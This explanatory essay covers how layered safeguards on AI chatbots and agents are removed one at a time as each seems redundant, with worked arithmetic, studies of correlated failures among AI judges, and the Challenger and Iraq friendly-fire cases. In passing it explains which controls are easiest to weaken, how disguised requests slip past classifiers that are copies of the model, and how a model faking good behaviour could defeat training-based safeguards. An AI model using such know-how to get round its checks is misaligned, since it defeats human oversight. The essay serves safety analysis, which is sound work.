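# How layered AI safeguards get removed one at a time as each looks redundant

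## What the layers are and what counts as removing one

Companies that build general-purpose AI systems, such as chatbots and software agents, protect them with several safeguards. They limit who may use a system, train the model to refuse certain requests, run programs that scan inputs and outputs, pay people to review suspicious cases, and test each system before release. A *layer* is a safeguard that can stop a harmful use or action by itself. A *stack* is all the layers that can keep a given hazard from causing harm. Stacks differ between hazards. For example, some layers that apply to a person asking for help with a poison don't apply to an agent about to delete a customer's files.

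Companies regularly add, retune and remove layers. They often have good reasons for removing one: it costs money, slows the product down, blocks harmless people, or seems to catch nothing that the other layers would miss. But a series of these decisions, each defensible when it was made, can leave a stack that nobody would have approved as a whole.

### A harmful request to a chatbot

Suppose somebody wants a commercial chatbot's help in making a chemical weapon. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) covers most of the safeguards this person would face. It documents the practices of members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers.

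The first layer is access checks, in which a developer may verify identities, exclude some countries, or reserve certain capabilities for approved customers. These checks keep out people who won't give a name and people the developer has already banned, but they inconvenience everyone else and require the developer to store personal data. A rate limit caps how many requests an account may send in a given time, whatever the requests contain. It slows down an attacker who needs thousands of tries to find a wording that works, but it slows down heavy legitimate users just as much. Both layers are account settings, so the team that runs the product can usually change them without involving anyone who works on the model.

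The next layer is an input classifier, a model that reads the request and blocks or flags it if it scores as harmful. Some developers prompt an ordinary language model to judge the text. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this takes little time to set up but adds computation and delay to every request, and that a smaller, cheaper model may be less accurate. Others train a dedicated classifier, which takes longer to build but often costs less to run. A linear probe, a simple statistical test on the main model's internal activations, is cheaper still, but developers generally have to retrain it for each new model version. All of these produce false positives, because a toxicology student may ask nearly the same question as a poisoner. The operator picks a threshold, the score above which the classifier blocks, and an engineer with access to the running system can change it by editing a number.

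If the request passes, the model itself may still refuse, because developers train models on examples of declined requests. Trained refusals handle the plain cases without a separate program. They fail against requests that an attacker rephrases, disguises or splits into innocent-looking steps, and heavy-handed training leads to over-refusal, where a model declines ordinary medical questions. Changing trained refusals usually takes another round of training, so the team that trains the model decides whether to do it. An output classifier then reads the answer, in some systems while the model is still producing it, and can cut it off partway. It catches dangerous answers to innocent-looking questions. It also uses computation, delays responses and flags some harmless answers, and the engineers who run the system can turn it off.

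Monitoring works on a longer timescale. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that search for signs of abuse, using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known material). Trained reviewers read the flagged conversations in context and can dismiss a case, send it on for deeper investigation, or find a violation that leads OpenAI to ban the person and their other accounts. If OpenAI sees an imminent and credible risk to others, it notifies law enforcement. Monitoring and review together catch what a check on a single message cannot, such as a plan spread over weeks of chats. But human review is slow and hard to scale, and it exposes users' conversations to strangers. A manager can weaken this layer without rewriting any software, by cutting reviewers or raising the score a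 case needs before a reviewer sees it.

*Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment techniques could serve censors, compares such controls by what it takes to modify them. Filtering the training data requires the whole training pipeline and very large computing resources. Changing a model's behaviour after training requires moderate to high expertise and access to its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Controls that act while the model runs require only runtime access, and the paper rates them easy to modify. So the layers that are easiest for a company to add are also the easiest to remove, probably with fewer people involved.

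### A dangerous action by an agent

An agent is a language model that plans over many steps and uses tools such as a web browser, a command line or a company's databases. Suppose a company tells an agent to free up space on a server, and the agent's plan includes deleting a database that another department still needs.

The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out controls for each stage of an agent's work. Input filters look for hostile instructions hidden in the material the agent reads. They find nothing here, since no outsider is involved. A plan check compares the intended steps with the rules for the task, and would catch the deletion if somebody had written a rule against it. A permission gate blocks the command if the agent's credentials do not cover it. If they do, a sandbox, which is a sealed-off environment with limited access to files and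 networks, can confine the damage. Some systems also pause for a person to approve risky steps. Anomaly detection and logs cannot prevent the deletion, but they let someone notice it afterwards and restore a backup. Strictly speaking, a log is not a layer, since it stops nothing until somebody reads it and acts.

Most of these controls make the agent slower or less useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by over 100 experts, notes that sandboxing is not always possible when a system must act directly in the world. Human approval is often impractical because decisions come too fast, and it is prone to automation bias, people's tendency to trust a system more than it deserves. Control over these layers also tends to be split among more people than with a chatbot. The developer sets the defaults, the customer's administrator issues credentials, and the user may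 be able to tell the agent to stop asking for approval.

### Layers that act before release

Two further layers apply before a system is released to the public. One is testing, which includes measuring what a model can do and red-teaming, where people deliberately attack it to find faults. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, counts pre-deployment evaluation among five current safeguard practices because its results inform the conditions of release and the design of the other safeguards. A company that cuts testing therefore also knows less about what its other safeguards need to do. Testing takes time and often requires special access to the model. Its results can also mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, since results vary with who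 attacks, for how many rounds and with which tools.

The other is staged rollout. The Frontier Model Forum sketches a sequence that starts with a small group of outside users or research partners under strict monitoring agreements, then adds verified commercial customers, credentialed researchers, and finally the general public. This exposes problems that appear only in real use, while few people can run into them. It also delays wider release and the revenue from it.

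Whoever controls the launch date can shorten either layer, so senior people usually make the decision. Some companies formalise it. NVIDIA's framework, as summarised in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, requires a business unit leader to approve models at its second-highest risk level and an independent committee to approve those at the highest. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists internal governance bodies alongside the technical safeguards. There is much less oversight outside the companies. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, there is no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

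### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

Engineers call the use of several layers *defence in depth*: harm should require all of them to fail at once. The nuclear industry worked the idea out in detail. In the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency describes five levels:

1. cautious design and good construction, to prevent abnormal operation;
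2. control and surveillance systems, to detect and correct abnormal operation when it happens anyway;
3. dedicated safety systems, for accidents that the designers foresaw;
4. measures to limit severe accidents;
5. emergency response outside the plant.

The group wanted these levels to be independent, so that a failure at one would not spread to the next. It gave special attention to fires, floods and earthquakes because each can damage several levels at once. It also wrote that having several elements of defence in a reactor "does not justify continued operation in the absence of one element."

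The layers' failure rates multiply only if the layers fail independently, which is hard to achieve in AI systems. *Correlated failure* means that several layers tend to fail on the same inputs or for the same reason. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safeguards for AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, calls defence in depth "not simple duplication" and recommends layers that draw on partly independent observations, models and authority. However, the Frontier Model Forum notes that the classifier guarding a model can be another instance of the same model. In that case, a disguised input that gets past one may well get past the other.

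Most people now picture layered defenses as the psychologist James Reason described them in *Human error* (2000), as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard through. Reason traced the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are slips and violations by people in direct contact with the system. Latent conditions arise from the decisions of designers, procedure writers and top managers, and can lie dormant for years. Reason wrote that these decisions "may be mistaken, but they need not be", so even a sensible choice to retire a safeguard can create a latent condition.

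The Swiss cheese picture, though, doesn't show a person removing a slice on purpose, or their reasons for doing so. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) points out that the model draws attention to randomness and away from deliberate action, and that the 2000 version left out the causal pathways in Reason's earlier diagrams. The paper also reports a survey of 85 people, mostly from health-care quality management, who said they knew the model well. When asked how to make a system safer, 89 per cent ticked plugging a hole and only 32 per cent ticked adding a slice. The figures are rough because the respondents were volunteers and the questionnaire was untested, but they suggest that people who use the metaphor think far more about holes than about the number of slices.

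AI developers have adopted the idea of defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a Swiss cheese diagram and notes that several developers refer to defence in depth in their safety frameworks, the published policies on which safeguards a model must have before further training or release. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) explains that developers use several techniques because each has limitations. OpenAI reports that it rebuilt its safety system for long-running agents around the same principle. The Frontier Model Forum describes its members' safeguards as complementary layers and adds that a model with stronger behavioural training might need fewer access restrictions. Relaxing one safeguard because another is strong is reasonable engineering, but it is also the basic form of the argument for removing a layer.

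### The forms of removal

A *removal* is any change that takes away some or all of a layer's protection. The word implies no blame. Switching to a better classifier that lets through more harmless requests, but no additional harmful ones, is not a removal.

The obvious way to remove a layer is to delete it, as when the developer shuts down the classifier or ends the review. The developer can also replace a layer, for example by using an automated check where a person used to read applications. The new layer may well do better on average, but replacement still counts as removal because a better average can hide failures on a type of case that only the old layer caught.

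Other removals weaken a layer without taking it out, so they don't show up on a diagram of the stack. A developer might narrow a layer's scope, so that a filter that covered every user now covers only new accounts. It might loosen a threshold, so that a classifier that blocked at a score of 0.7 now blocks at 0.9. Or it might make a requirement optional, so that a test every release had to pass is now run only if a team requests it, or customers can switch approval off in their settings.

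A layer can also be lost without anyone deciding to remove it, when it still exists but people have stopped attending to it. For example, reviewers approve whatever appears on the screen, alerts go to a mailbox that nobody opens, or a probe built for last year's model still runs on this year's. Researchers who study organisations call the slow processes behind this practical drift and the normalization of deviance.

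All of these are acts or omissions by the operator, meaning the developer or another company that runs the system. Attacks by outsiders are a separate subject. An attacker might disguise a request to get past a classifier, spread it over several accounts, or retrain a model on a few dozen harmful examples until it stops refusing. These attacks exploit holes in layers that the operator has kept. Such holes will always exist to some degree, and Clifford, in *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview for policymakers, judges none of the current methods wholly reliable. When the operator removes a layer, however, attackers no longer have to defeat it.

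The Frontier Model Forum's description of special access shows how sensible changes can add up. A developer might give verified medical researchers a version of a model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens, because they need it for vaccine work. To compensate, the developer might monitor those users more closely for unusual activity. But the Forum observes that where users handle sensitive or classified information, access controls without detailed monitoring might be more appropriate. Each step has a good reason, and the outcome may be acceptable for a small, well-vetted group. Even so, the identity check is now the main layer, because the model refuses these users less and the developer does little monitoring. A company that reaches this arrangement one change at a time may never have to defend it as a whole, as anyone proposing it at the outset would have.

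## Why a layer that works can look unnecessary

A company that wants to drop a layer usually starts by asking what it catches that the other layers miss. The answer depends as much on the other layers as on the layer itself, so a safeguard that stops nine in ten attacks on its own can add almost no protection.

### The product of the misses

Suppose the first layer in a stack misses a fraction *m*₁ of harmful attempts, the second misses *m*₂, and so on through *n* layers. Suppose also that the layers fail independently, meaning that an attempt which slips past one of them is no more likely than any other to slip past the next. The share of attempts that gets through the whole stack is then

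*m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) applies this formula to a chatbot, using illustrative figures. Against one kind of attack, the model refuses 60 per cent of attempts, an input classifier catches 70 per cent and an output filter catches 50 per cent. Multiplying the miss rates (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5) gives 0.06, so the three layers together let through 6 per cent of attempts, compared with 40 per cent for the model alone.

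A layer's *marginal value* is the harm it prevents that the rest of the current stack would not. It equals the rise in the share getting through when the layer is removed. Without the output filter, that share is 0.4 × 0.3, or 12 per cent, compared with 6 per cent with the filter in place. The filter's marginal value is therefore 6 percentage points, even though it catches half of what reaches it.

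A layer can be much more or less useful against a different hazard. In the same model, a request for a document the user has no right to see always gets past the refusals and both classifiers, and only a permission check on the documents stops it.

### Four layers and 100,000 attempts

Suppose a company faces 100,000 harmful attempts a year and has four independent layers, each of which misses 10 per cent. The first layer stops 90,000 attempts and lets 10,000 through. The second stops 9,000, the third 900 and the fourth 90, which leaves ten that get past all four.

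The four layers are equally good, but the first makes nearly 250 correct blocks a day and the fourth makes about one every four days. A manager looking for something to cut would naturally start with the fourth. If engineers moved that layer to the front, it would stop 90,000 attempts a year and look essential, and whichever layer ended up last would seem unnecessary instead.

Removing any one of the four layers lets 100 attempts through instead of 10. Each layer's marginal value is therefore 90 prevented attacks a year, as long as the other three remain. The first layer's 90,000 blocks overstate its marginal value a thousandfold, because the other three would have stopped nearly all of those attempts anyway. The last layer's 90 blocks happen to equal its marginal value, so the manager has the right figure.

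Successful attacks multiply when the company repeats the exercise. With the fourth layer gone, 100 attempts get through, and the third layer is now the one that catches the fewest. Removing it raises the total to 1,000, and removing the second raises it to 10,000. Each decision increased successful attacks tenfold, so the three together increased them a thousandfold from the original stack. Nobody had a reason to calculate that total, because each decision was compared only with the stack in place at the time.

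A review could miss a tenfold rise in successful attacks because companies often track the share of attempts they block. At the first step, that share falls only from 99.99 per cent to 99.9 per cent, which looks negligible. The later steps in this example would be harder to overlook, since they add 900 and then 9,000 successful attacks.

Loosening a layer is easier to miss than removing it. Suppose the company keeps all four layers but loosens their thresholds one at a time, so that each layer misses 20 per cent instead of 10. The number of attempts getting through doubles with each change, from 10 to 20, 40, 80 and finally 160. Sixteen times as many attempts now get through, but the stack still blocks more than 99.8 per cent of them.

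### What false positives do to the picture

So far this example has ignored the fourth layer's false positives. Suppose the service also receives 100 million harmless requests a year, and the fourth layer wrongly blocks one in every 1,000 of them. That makes 100,000 false positives against 90 correct blocks, so fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its blocks is correct. If a reviewer read 500 of the blocks at random, the odds are nearly two to one that all of them would be mistakes, and the layer would seem to do only harm.

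At the front of the stack, the same layer would make 90,000 correct blocks and 100,000 wrong ones, so nearly half of its blocks would be correct. It would be no better at telling an attacker from a student, but in its original position, the layers ahead of it had already removed most of the attackers.

A harmful attempt has to get past every layer, so the layers' miss rates multiply, but a harmless request fails if any layer blocks it, so their false positive rates roughly add up. In Darapaneni and colleagues' model, the input and output classifiers together wrongly block 4.9 per cent of legitimate requests. Each new layer of similar quality adds about as many false positives as the one before it but prevents less harm.

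At some point another layer is not worth having, and a company that has passed that point is right to remove the extra layers. In the example, the fourth layer blocks about 1,100 harmless requests for every successful attack it prevents. That is a poor trade if the attack would produce an offensive joke, but it may be a good one if the attack would produce working instructions for a nerve agent. The share of correct blocks is not enough to decide whether a layer is worth keeping, because it doesn't measure how bad the prevented harm would have been.

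### "Either can go" and "both can go"

The central fallacy is to conclude that because any one layer can be removed without loss, all of them can. Suppose there are only two layers, and both stop the same 95 of every 100 attacks and miss the same five. If the company removes either one, five attacks still get through, so each layer has a marginal value of zero and a sound test of removing it will show no loss. If the company removes both, all 100 attacks get through.

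People make this mistake because they usually hear the finding without its condition. "Layer A is redundant" means that layer A is redundant as long as layer B stays, and the report on layer B likewise assumes that layer A stays. Two teams can each accurately report in the same month that their own layer is redundant, and then both switch their layers off.

Removing layers one at a time is safer if someone retests after each removal. Once layer A is gone, layer B's marginal value rises from 0 to 95, and a new test would show this. A company that relies on last year's finding about layer B will miss the change. Retesting doesn't solve the problem in the four-layer example, where the total creeps up even if every test is accurate and up to date, because each test uses the latest stack as its baseline.

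In both examples, the layers' marginal values add up to far less than the value of the whole stack. The two identical layers each have a marginal value of zero, but together they stop 95 attacks in 100. The four independent layers have marginal values of 90 each, or 360 in all, but together they stop 99,990. A company that justifies each safeguard by its marginal value therefore leaves almost all of the stack's protection out of its accounting.

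The nuclear advisers hold that having other defences doesn't justify running a reactor with one missing. This position avoids the error by ruling out the removal of even one layer. It also means paying for some layers that the plant could safely do without, an expense that is easier to justify for a reactor than for a chatbot.

### What a clean record is worth

A natural compromise is to switch a layer off for a trial period and see whether anything goes wrong. Usually nothing does, but this is weaker evidence that the layer is unnecessary than it seems, especially if the failures it prevents are rare.

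Surgeons have the same problem when no patient has yet died from a new operation. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a rule for such cases in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If an event has not happened in *n* patients, and *n* is above 30, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5 per cent when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So 300 trials without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 1 in 100.

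The sample size for judging a safeguard is the number of harmful attempts it faced. If a company handles ten million requests in a month with no known incident, but only 300 of them were serious attempts to cause harm, its sample size is 300. The company has then shown only that its safeguards together probably stop at least 99 per cent of serious attempts.

In the running example, the full stack misses 1 harmful attempt in 10,000. Suppose the company switches off the fourth layer and wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the remaining three are at least as good as the four were. They would have to block 30,000 harmful attempts in a row, which is more than three months' worth. Even a stack that misses only 1 in 10,000 would pass that test only about one time in 20. A shorter trial would be easier to pass but would provide weaker evidence.

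This calculation assumes that the company notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, recommends asking of any report of zero events how thorough the detection was, and how many patients the researchers studied for how long. Detection is a serious weakness for AI systems, because someone who gets dangerous help from a chatbot has no reason to report it.

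Suppose the company notices one in ten successful attacks. With the fourth layer off, about eight attacks succeed in a month, ten times as many as before, but there is still about a 43 per cent chance that the company notices none of them. If the layer being tested is itself a form of monitoring, switching it off makes the company even more likely to notice nothing.

The rule also assumes that attempts are independent. Many attempts in a month may come from the same few people using the same tricks, which would make the effective *n* smaller than the count. Attackers may also not yet have discovered that the layer is off during a trial, so the trial probably understates what would happen after a permanent removal.

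Testing can't show that a system will almost never fail. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, reached this conclusion about software. It added that experiments can't justify assuming, at that level of reliability, that separately written programs fail independently. A company that quotes a minuscule failure rate for its stack has therefore probably multiplied the rates of the individual layers, which is valid only if the layers fail independently.

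### When layers fail together

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the benefit of layering depends on whether the layers fail independently. They imagine ten safety techniques, each with a 0.1 probability of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the chance is one in ten, and nine of the techniques add no protection.

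The classic evidence that independence fails in practice comes from software. In the 1980s some engineers proposed making critical programs safer by having separate teams write several versions and taking a vote among their outputs. Knight and Leveson tested the idea in 1984 and published their full results in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from a single specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random cases.

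Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and in a preliminary analysis every shared fault turned up at both universities. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line.

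Knight and Leveson suggested two explanations. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or compilers and testing may remove the faults peculiar to one program and leave the subtle ones that many programs share. If the second explanation is right, testing each version carefully makes the versions more reliable but also makes their remaining failures more alike.

Knight and Leveson were cautious about how far the result applied. The programs were small and all solved the same problem, and the finding did not mean that multiple versions were useless. Some supporters of the method still attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed it.

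The first explanation has a simple mathematical form. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses it to estimate how often a flaw made by one AI model escapes another that checks its work, building on earlier models of software failure by Eckhardt and Lee. Applied to two layers, it gives:

share missed by both = (average miss of the first × average miss of the second) + covariance.

The covariance measures how much the same attempts tend to be hard for both layers to catch. If it is zero, the product formula holds. It is positive when attempts that are hard for one layer tend to be hard for the other, even if neither layer influences the other.

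Suppose 90,000 of the 100,000 attempts are crude and each layer misses 2 per cent of them, while the other 10,000 are clever and each layer misses 82 per cent of those. Each layer still misses 10 per cent overall, so in separate tests it would look the same as the layers in the original example. The table shows how large the effect can be by comparing how many attempts get through in the original example, in this one, and in a third where all the layers miss the same 10,000.

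| Layers left | Independent failures | Some attempts hard for every layer | Identical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 4,521 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 100 | 5,514 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 6,760 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

In the middle column, the full stack lets through about 450 times as many attacks as the product formula predicts. Removing three layers then roughly doubles the harm, compared with a thousandfold increase when the layers are independent. Correlation therefore makes some layers more dispensable than the formula suggests, but it also makes even the full stack weaker than its owners think.

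### Correlated errors among AI models

AI developers have particular reason to worry about this, because many of their layers are themselves language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies and designs. A second model from a competitor is therefore less independent than one might hope, and using more accurate models may not help.

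*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a stronger version of the same pattern in a narrower field. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, which was worse than the best single model at 90.5 per cent. In a safeguard stack, however, one layer is enough to block a request. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, so even a group with strongly correlated errors can contain a model that is right when most of the others are wrong.

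Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used the original specification and varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Some programs written by different agents in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs. Many made the same geometrical mistake about the smallest circle that encloses three points.

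Redundancy still helped. When the researchers grouped the programs in threes and let each group vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per group. Voting removes failures that only one program makes, but not those that two or three share. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times.

These experiments measured quiz answers and geometry programs, so they are indirect evidence about safeguards. Dung and Mai study AI safety directly, but through argument rather than experiment. They take seven methods for making a model safe through its training or design, and ask which of seven general conditions might defeat each one. The conditions include a sudden jump in capabilities, a model that learns early to fake good behaviour, and tasks where judging an answer is no easier than producing it.

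Three of the cheaper methods share almost all their weaknesses. One trains a model on human ratings of its answers, another uses ratings from an AI, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. A model that learned early to fake good behaviour might defeat all three. Other methods have fewer weaknesses in common. Dung and Mai think that having AI systems debate in front of a human judge would complement a technique that edits a model's internal representations, because each addresses most of the other's weaknesses. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they leave out monitoring and other controls on a finished model, which may well fail for different reasons.

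Ordinary signs of independence are also unreliable. Ghanem argues that independence is a property of a pair of checks and can't be inferred from an organisation chart. Two departments may have separate managers and budgets but use the same model, or models trained on the same public data. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that if an input classifier can't read a language in an unfamiliar script, the output classifier probably can't either, so miss rates measured in English don't apply to people who use that language.

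### Telling two kinds of quiet layer apart

A layer can block few attacks for two reasons. In the independent example, the fourth layer receives only 100 attempts a year and stops 90 of them, because the other layers have already stopped the rest. It would stop far more if one of those layers were removed. With identical failures, the fourth layer receives 10,000 attempts and stops none, because it misses the same attacks as the others. The company can remove it without loss, but should also conclude that its estimate of 10 successful attacks a year was a thousand times too low. Counting blocked attacks can't distinguish the two cases, because the count leaves out attacks that no layer caught. The company would need to test the layers deliberately with known attacks.

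*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) ran such a test on safeguards for AI agents, using 560 proposed actions that a safeguard ought to block. One layer used fixed rules to look for patterns in the action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges. The rule layer missed 13.4 per cent of the actions and one judge missed 10.5 per cent, so by the product formula 1.4 per cent should have got past both. In fact, 1.3 per cent did. Two judges that each missed 10.5 per cent should together have missed 1.1 per cent, but they missed 5.2 per cent. A pair of judges was worth between about 1.2 and 1.6 independent layers, depending on how one treats cases that a judge referred to a human.

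A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to what it added to the others. An expanded set of rules reduced the rule layer's own misses by 20 per cent, but a stack of three judges already caught all the new cases. A crude blocklist missed 86 per cent of the actions on its own, yet it caught a few that had got past three judges. A company that ranked its safeguards by their individual scores would have adopted the expanded rules and probably cut the blocklist.

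Independence is not enough either. The rule layer missed 53 per cent of a set of cloud-computing actions that the standard rules had not targeted, so it could at best halve what got past the other layer. Yang also used a fixed list of actions, with no attacker adapting to the safeguards. Someone who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched, leaving only the judges to catch it.

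## How organisations drift away from their own rules

The arithmetic shows why a sound layer can look unnecessary, but not how an organisation comes to remove it. Accident researchers have given three main accounts of how organisations drift from their rules. In Diane Vaughan's, people formally review each departure from a standard and accept it. In Scott Snook's, separate units adapt their daily work until it no longer matches the written procedure. In Jens Rasmussen's, pressure to save money and effort moves everybody towards the limit of safe operation. The accounts differ on how a safeguard disappears and who could notice, though writers often treat them as interchangeable.

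### Vaughan: the Space Shuttle's O-rings

Vaughan, a sociologist, set out the *normalization of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which explains how NASA came to launch the Space Shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. Each joint had two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, so that the second could hold if the first failed. The designers expected no damage to either.

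Tests in 1977, before the shuttle's first flight, suggested that the joint opened slightly under pressure, which might stop the second ring from sealing. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the contractor, Morton Thiokol, did not accept what the early tests implied, and that NASA did not accept its own engineers' judgment that the design was unacceptable.

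On the second flight, in November 1981, gas burned away 0.053 inches of a primary ring. Engineers blamed faults in the putty that shielded the rings, and changed how technicians applied it. They also cut pieces out of some rings to see how much damage a ring could take, and found that one still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. The next few flights came back with little or no damage, which seemed to confirm the diagnosis. In practice, engineers now accepted a damaged ring if the damage was less than the tests had shown a ring could survive.

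In December 1982 NASA reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1", which the Presidential Commission explains as a point of failure without backup that could destroy the vehicle or kill its crew. Many engineers still counted on the second ring because they expected it to fail only in rare conditions. NASA no longer formally treated that ring as a backup, but people continued to rely on it when they judged damage to the first ring acceptable.

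Erosion returned in 1984 and became common. Thiokol calculated the deepest erosion it thought possible. A ring had survived slightly deeper erosion in tests, and engineers came to expect damage within the calculated limit. After an unusually cold launch in January 1985, they found that gas had blown past a primary ring. They suspected the cold, but such weather was rare in Florida. On a flight that April, a primary ring failed to seal and gas eroded the ring behind it. NASA responded in July with a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone had resolved the problem or justified going ahead. The manager of the booster project waived the constraint for one flight after another, including Challenger's last.

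*Rasmussen and practical drift*, an introduction to research on drift, reports that the rings had been damaged on 14 of 24 flights by that time. On the eve of the launch, Thiokol's engineers warned about the cold. But they did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

Vaughan's book describes the process as a cycle of five steps:

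1. a signal of possible danger, such as a burned ring;
2. an official act acknowledging the danger;
3. a review of the evidence;
4. an official act accepting the risk;
5. another launch.

In each cycle, reviewers compared new damage with the damage they had accepted in the previous cycle rather than with the original design. The company in the four-layer example makes the same mistake.

*System Effects*, Vaughan's later chapter on NASA's two shuttle disasters, explains why the many warnings alarmed so few people. Some signals were mixed, because an undamaged flight followed a damaged one. Others were weak, because the circumstances of an incident were so unusual that nobody expected it to happen again. Eventually the signals became routine, and engineers took regular damage as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted.

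Vaughan found that people at NASA mostly followed the rules as they understood them. She told Times Higher Education, in *Risk in the rules*, that she began by examining what she came to call "alleged" rule violations. A waiver at NASA was an established procedure, with reasons and a record, rather than a way to evade the rules. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes a passage in which Vaughan writes that no one was playing "Russian roulette". Engineering analysis and the safe return of each mission had convinced people that it was safe to fly. Because they had followed every rule, they also believed they had done all they could for safety.

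Oversight did not correct them. NASA's Flight Readiness Review had four tiers and encouraged people to challenge each other, but senior reviewers depended on the project's engineers for information and mostly ratified what they were given. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, because the organisation's division of labour kept people from seeing how serious the problem was, even though nobody hid it. The internal safety staff got their money and authority from the agency they were checking, and couldn't run their own tests.

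The Presidential Commission took a harsher view than Vaughan, finding that NASA minimised the joint problems in briefings to management and that risk-taking escalated apparently "because they got away with it the last time". The two accounts match on most of the sequence of events but differ on how far managers should have known better. Vaughan's is more worrying for anyone designing safeguards because, on her account, replacing careless managers with careful ones would not have been enough.

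The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 gives her account some support. Foam had repeatedly broken off the fuel tank on earlier flights, and engineers had come to treat it as a maintenance matter. The accident board found few differences between the organisational causes of the two disasters. The comparison was only partly independent of Vaughan's account, because she worked on the board's staff and the board relied on her analysis of Challenger.

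### Snook: two helicopters over Iraq

On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The weather was clear, and an AWACS plane, a flying radar and control centre, was supposed to be directing both flights. Almost two years of investigation produced no culprit, according to the publisher of Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000). Snook, an army officer and organisational researcher, concluded that the main cause was *practical drift*, in which what people do slowly moves away from written procedure.

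Snook's theory has four stages, which he calls designed, engineered, applied and failed. Planners first design rules for the worst case, in which every unit depends closely on the others. When the rules come into force, daily work is usually calmer than the planners assumed, and many of the rules seem excessive. Units then apply their own versions, dropping steps that get in the way. Nothing bad happens, so the local practice becomes normal. Eventually an event makes the units depend on each other again, and each follows its own habits while assuming that the rest still follow the original rules.

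*The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, is the best short account of how this happened in Iraq. The rules required fighters to sweep the no-fly zone for hostile aircraft before any other allied aircraft entered. The Black Hawk helicopters flew so often to a town just inside the zone that they had an exemption, but nobody told the fighter pilots about it. Allied aircraft were also supposed to change their identification code and radio frequency on entering the zone, but the Black Hawk pilots didn't know there was a separate code and stayed on the frequency used outside the zone.

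The AWACS crews had adapted as well. One controller handled aircraft on the way to the zone and another took over inside it. Because the helicopters usually stayed near the border, crews had stopped handing them over, probably to save the effort of doing it twice on a short trip. That worked until the helicopters flew deep into the zone. Then the zone controller didn't know they were there, and the first controller thought they were still near the border.

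The fighter pilots saw two slow aircraft that did not return the right code. The lead pilot flew past, misidentified them as Russian-made Iraqi helicopters, and fired without waiting for the approval the rules required. His wingman had never positively identified them.

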